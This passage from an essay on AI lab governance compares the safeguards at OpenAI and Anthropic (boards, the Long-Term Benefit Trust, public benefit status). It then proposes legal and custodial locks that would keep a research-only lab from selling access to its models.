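But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill doubts that they can ignore the potential profits. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which helps a little. Altman, or someone he designates, still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release. The agreement also doesn't limit sales of a model that everyone thinks is safe. OpenAI's mission statement originally said the non-profit would be free of any need for financial return, but OpenAI dropped those words in 2019, so by 2025 the attorneys general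 had no promise against selling to enforce.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed their safeguard before there was much money at stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and would elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. The company didn't expect the trustees to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy", which presumably includes most decisions to sell access.

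The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with the required supermajority rising as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. It protects investors from reckless trustees, but it also makes the trustees more likely to give way to investors. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out another weakness, which is that the company itself and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, even though the trust is supposed to restrain them.

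Outsiders couldn't check most of this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written six weeks before the share offering, inferred from the company's charter that the trust controlled four of the seven board seats, one of them empty. The trust agreement was not public. The charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and a study-only lab could usefully copy that rule.

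The offering made Anthropic's founders a second centre of power. One special share now gives the seven of them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trust elects the other four, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can't appoint or remove one of them without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the committee refuses, it can put the question to a vote of the employees, according to TechCrunch. So the founders and employees together can deny the trust its majority. Both groups also have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares, though the founders have pledged to give most of theirs away.

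The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew. One of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he did anything wrong, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company is not fully independent of it. A study-only lab could bar trustees from working for it for several years after they leave the trust.

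Ordinary investors have very little say in this, and Anthropic sells access anyway. It faces commercial pressure through contracts as well as votes. Google, Nvidia and five other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the offering, and most of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no sign that any supplier has used those rights to pressure it. A study-only lab that signed long contracts for compute would give its suppliers similar power over it, and it would have no sales to pay them from.

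### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both companies also rely on public benefit status, which constrains them only loosely. Directors must weigh profit, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people the company affects. Under its charter, Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for the lasting good of humanity. A board could use those grounds to justify either refusing to sell a model or selling it widely.

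Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that public benefit corporation status mostly protects directors who turn money down. Twitter's directors, for example, could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed more than the price. That would help a study-only lab fend off a takeover. But only shareholders can sue to make directors balance profit against other interests, and they need 2% of the stock or $2 million of it, according to SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets*. Shareholders would rarely sue a lab for selling access if the sales made them money.

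### Stronger locks

The conflict is much weaker when there are no investors to disappoint. Fried and Reiter mention Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, commercial firms that are controlled by mission-driven bodies and have no outside investors. A study-only lab could start as a non-profit with no shareholders and add further safeguards against selling access.

| Lock | Who could enforce it | Who could undo it |
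|---|---|---|
| Non-profit with no shareholders | a state attorney general | the directors, by setting up a company that takes investors |
| Ban on sales in the charter | an attorney general, or an outsider whose consent the charter requires | the directors, if they can amend the charter alone |
| Another charity that inherits everything if the lab sells | that charity, in court | the lab and the charity, by a deal |
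| Yearly payments with conditions | the funder | the funder, or a richer one who replaces it |
| Third party holds the model | the third party | the third party and the lab together, or a government |
| Deleting the model | nobody needs to | nobody, though the lab could train another |

Being a non-profit with no shareholders isn't enough, because OpenAI was one until 2019. The charter would also have to ban licensing, paid partnerships and moving the model into another company, and the directors must not be able to change the ban alone. At Ben & Jerry's, a new owner was able to change the rules that governed the board. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2025 a new owner changed the company's bylaws to add a nine-year limit that also counted past service, which disqualified the chair and two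 other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. They are challenging the changes in court but have already lost their seats.

Outside enforcement is patchy too. An attorney general has thousands of charities to watch and may not understand a dispute about AI models. Donors have trouble enforcing the purpose of a gift once they have made it. Musk, OpenAI's largest early donor, sued over its change of direction, and a jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

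Giving someone a financial reason to sue would help. The terms of the lab's founding gift could require it to hand its remaining money and its models' earnings to a named charity, such as a hospital or university, if it ever sold access. The charity would then watch the lab closely, because on the middle budget it could gain billions. Shareholders elsewhere enforce their rights for the same reason.

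Funders can best enforce their conditions while they still have money to withhold. Donors who hand over all the cash at the start to avoid a conflict of interest would have nothing left to withhold if the lab broke its promise. An independent trustee could instead hold the cash and pay out part of it each year, as long as the lab hasn't sold access.

The most useful addition would probably be to keep the finished model's parameters on a third party's machines, where the lab's researchers could run experiments but not make copies or serve customers. A university or a public computing centre could do this, but a cloud company that sells AI would be a bad choice. If nine-tenths of the staff left for a competitor, as OpenAI's threatened to, they would leave without the model but would still know how to build another. In the middle budget, the final training run costs $0.3 billion and the experiments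 needed to work out how to do it cost $1.4 billion, so a competitor could build a similar model for a fraction of what the lab had spent.

The promise not to sell access may not have to last long for any one model. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, so about a year after training, customers could probably download a model as good. A lab that trained one model, studied it for three years and closed would face most of the temptation to sell at the start, when it still had its funding, but a lab that trained a new model every year would face it again each year.

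### Should the promise be breakable?

Suppose a new virus is spreading and the lab's model could design a treatment. Researchers might need months to find the treatment by inspecting the model, but only an afternoon if they asked it. If the lab had made it impossible to break its promise to only study the model, it couldn't ask, and people would die in the meantime.

There are also less dramatic reasons to leave an escape clause. Anthropic defended its own by saying that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try, and a study-only lab would be an even less familiar institution. Fried and Reiter worry more about guardians who answer to nobody. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end the company's licence in Israel, and after a fight the licensee could sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter also argue that a few companies with guardians do little good if competitors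 take the business they turn down. Likewise, a lab that withholds its model protects nobody if other companies already sell one that is equally strong.

Almost any sale can look like a way to rescue people. OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that their products help people, and they may well be right. A study-only lab that could sell its model whenever the benefits seemed large enough would have roughly as much freedom to sell as a public benefit corporation has now.

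A better exception would allow emergency use but no revenue. The lab could answer a health authority's questions for free, for a limited time, if the custodian and the charity that stands to inherit both agreed. The model would stay on the custodian's machines, and only approved people could query it. This would still let a possibly dangerous model influence the world, which the lab exists to avoid, so the people deciding would need to know what the lab's researchers had found inside the model.
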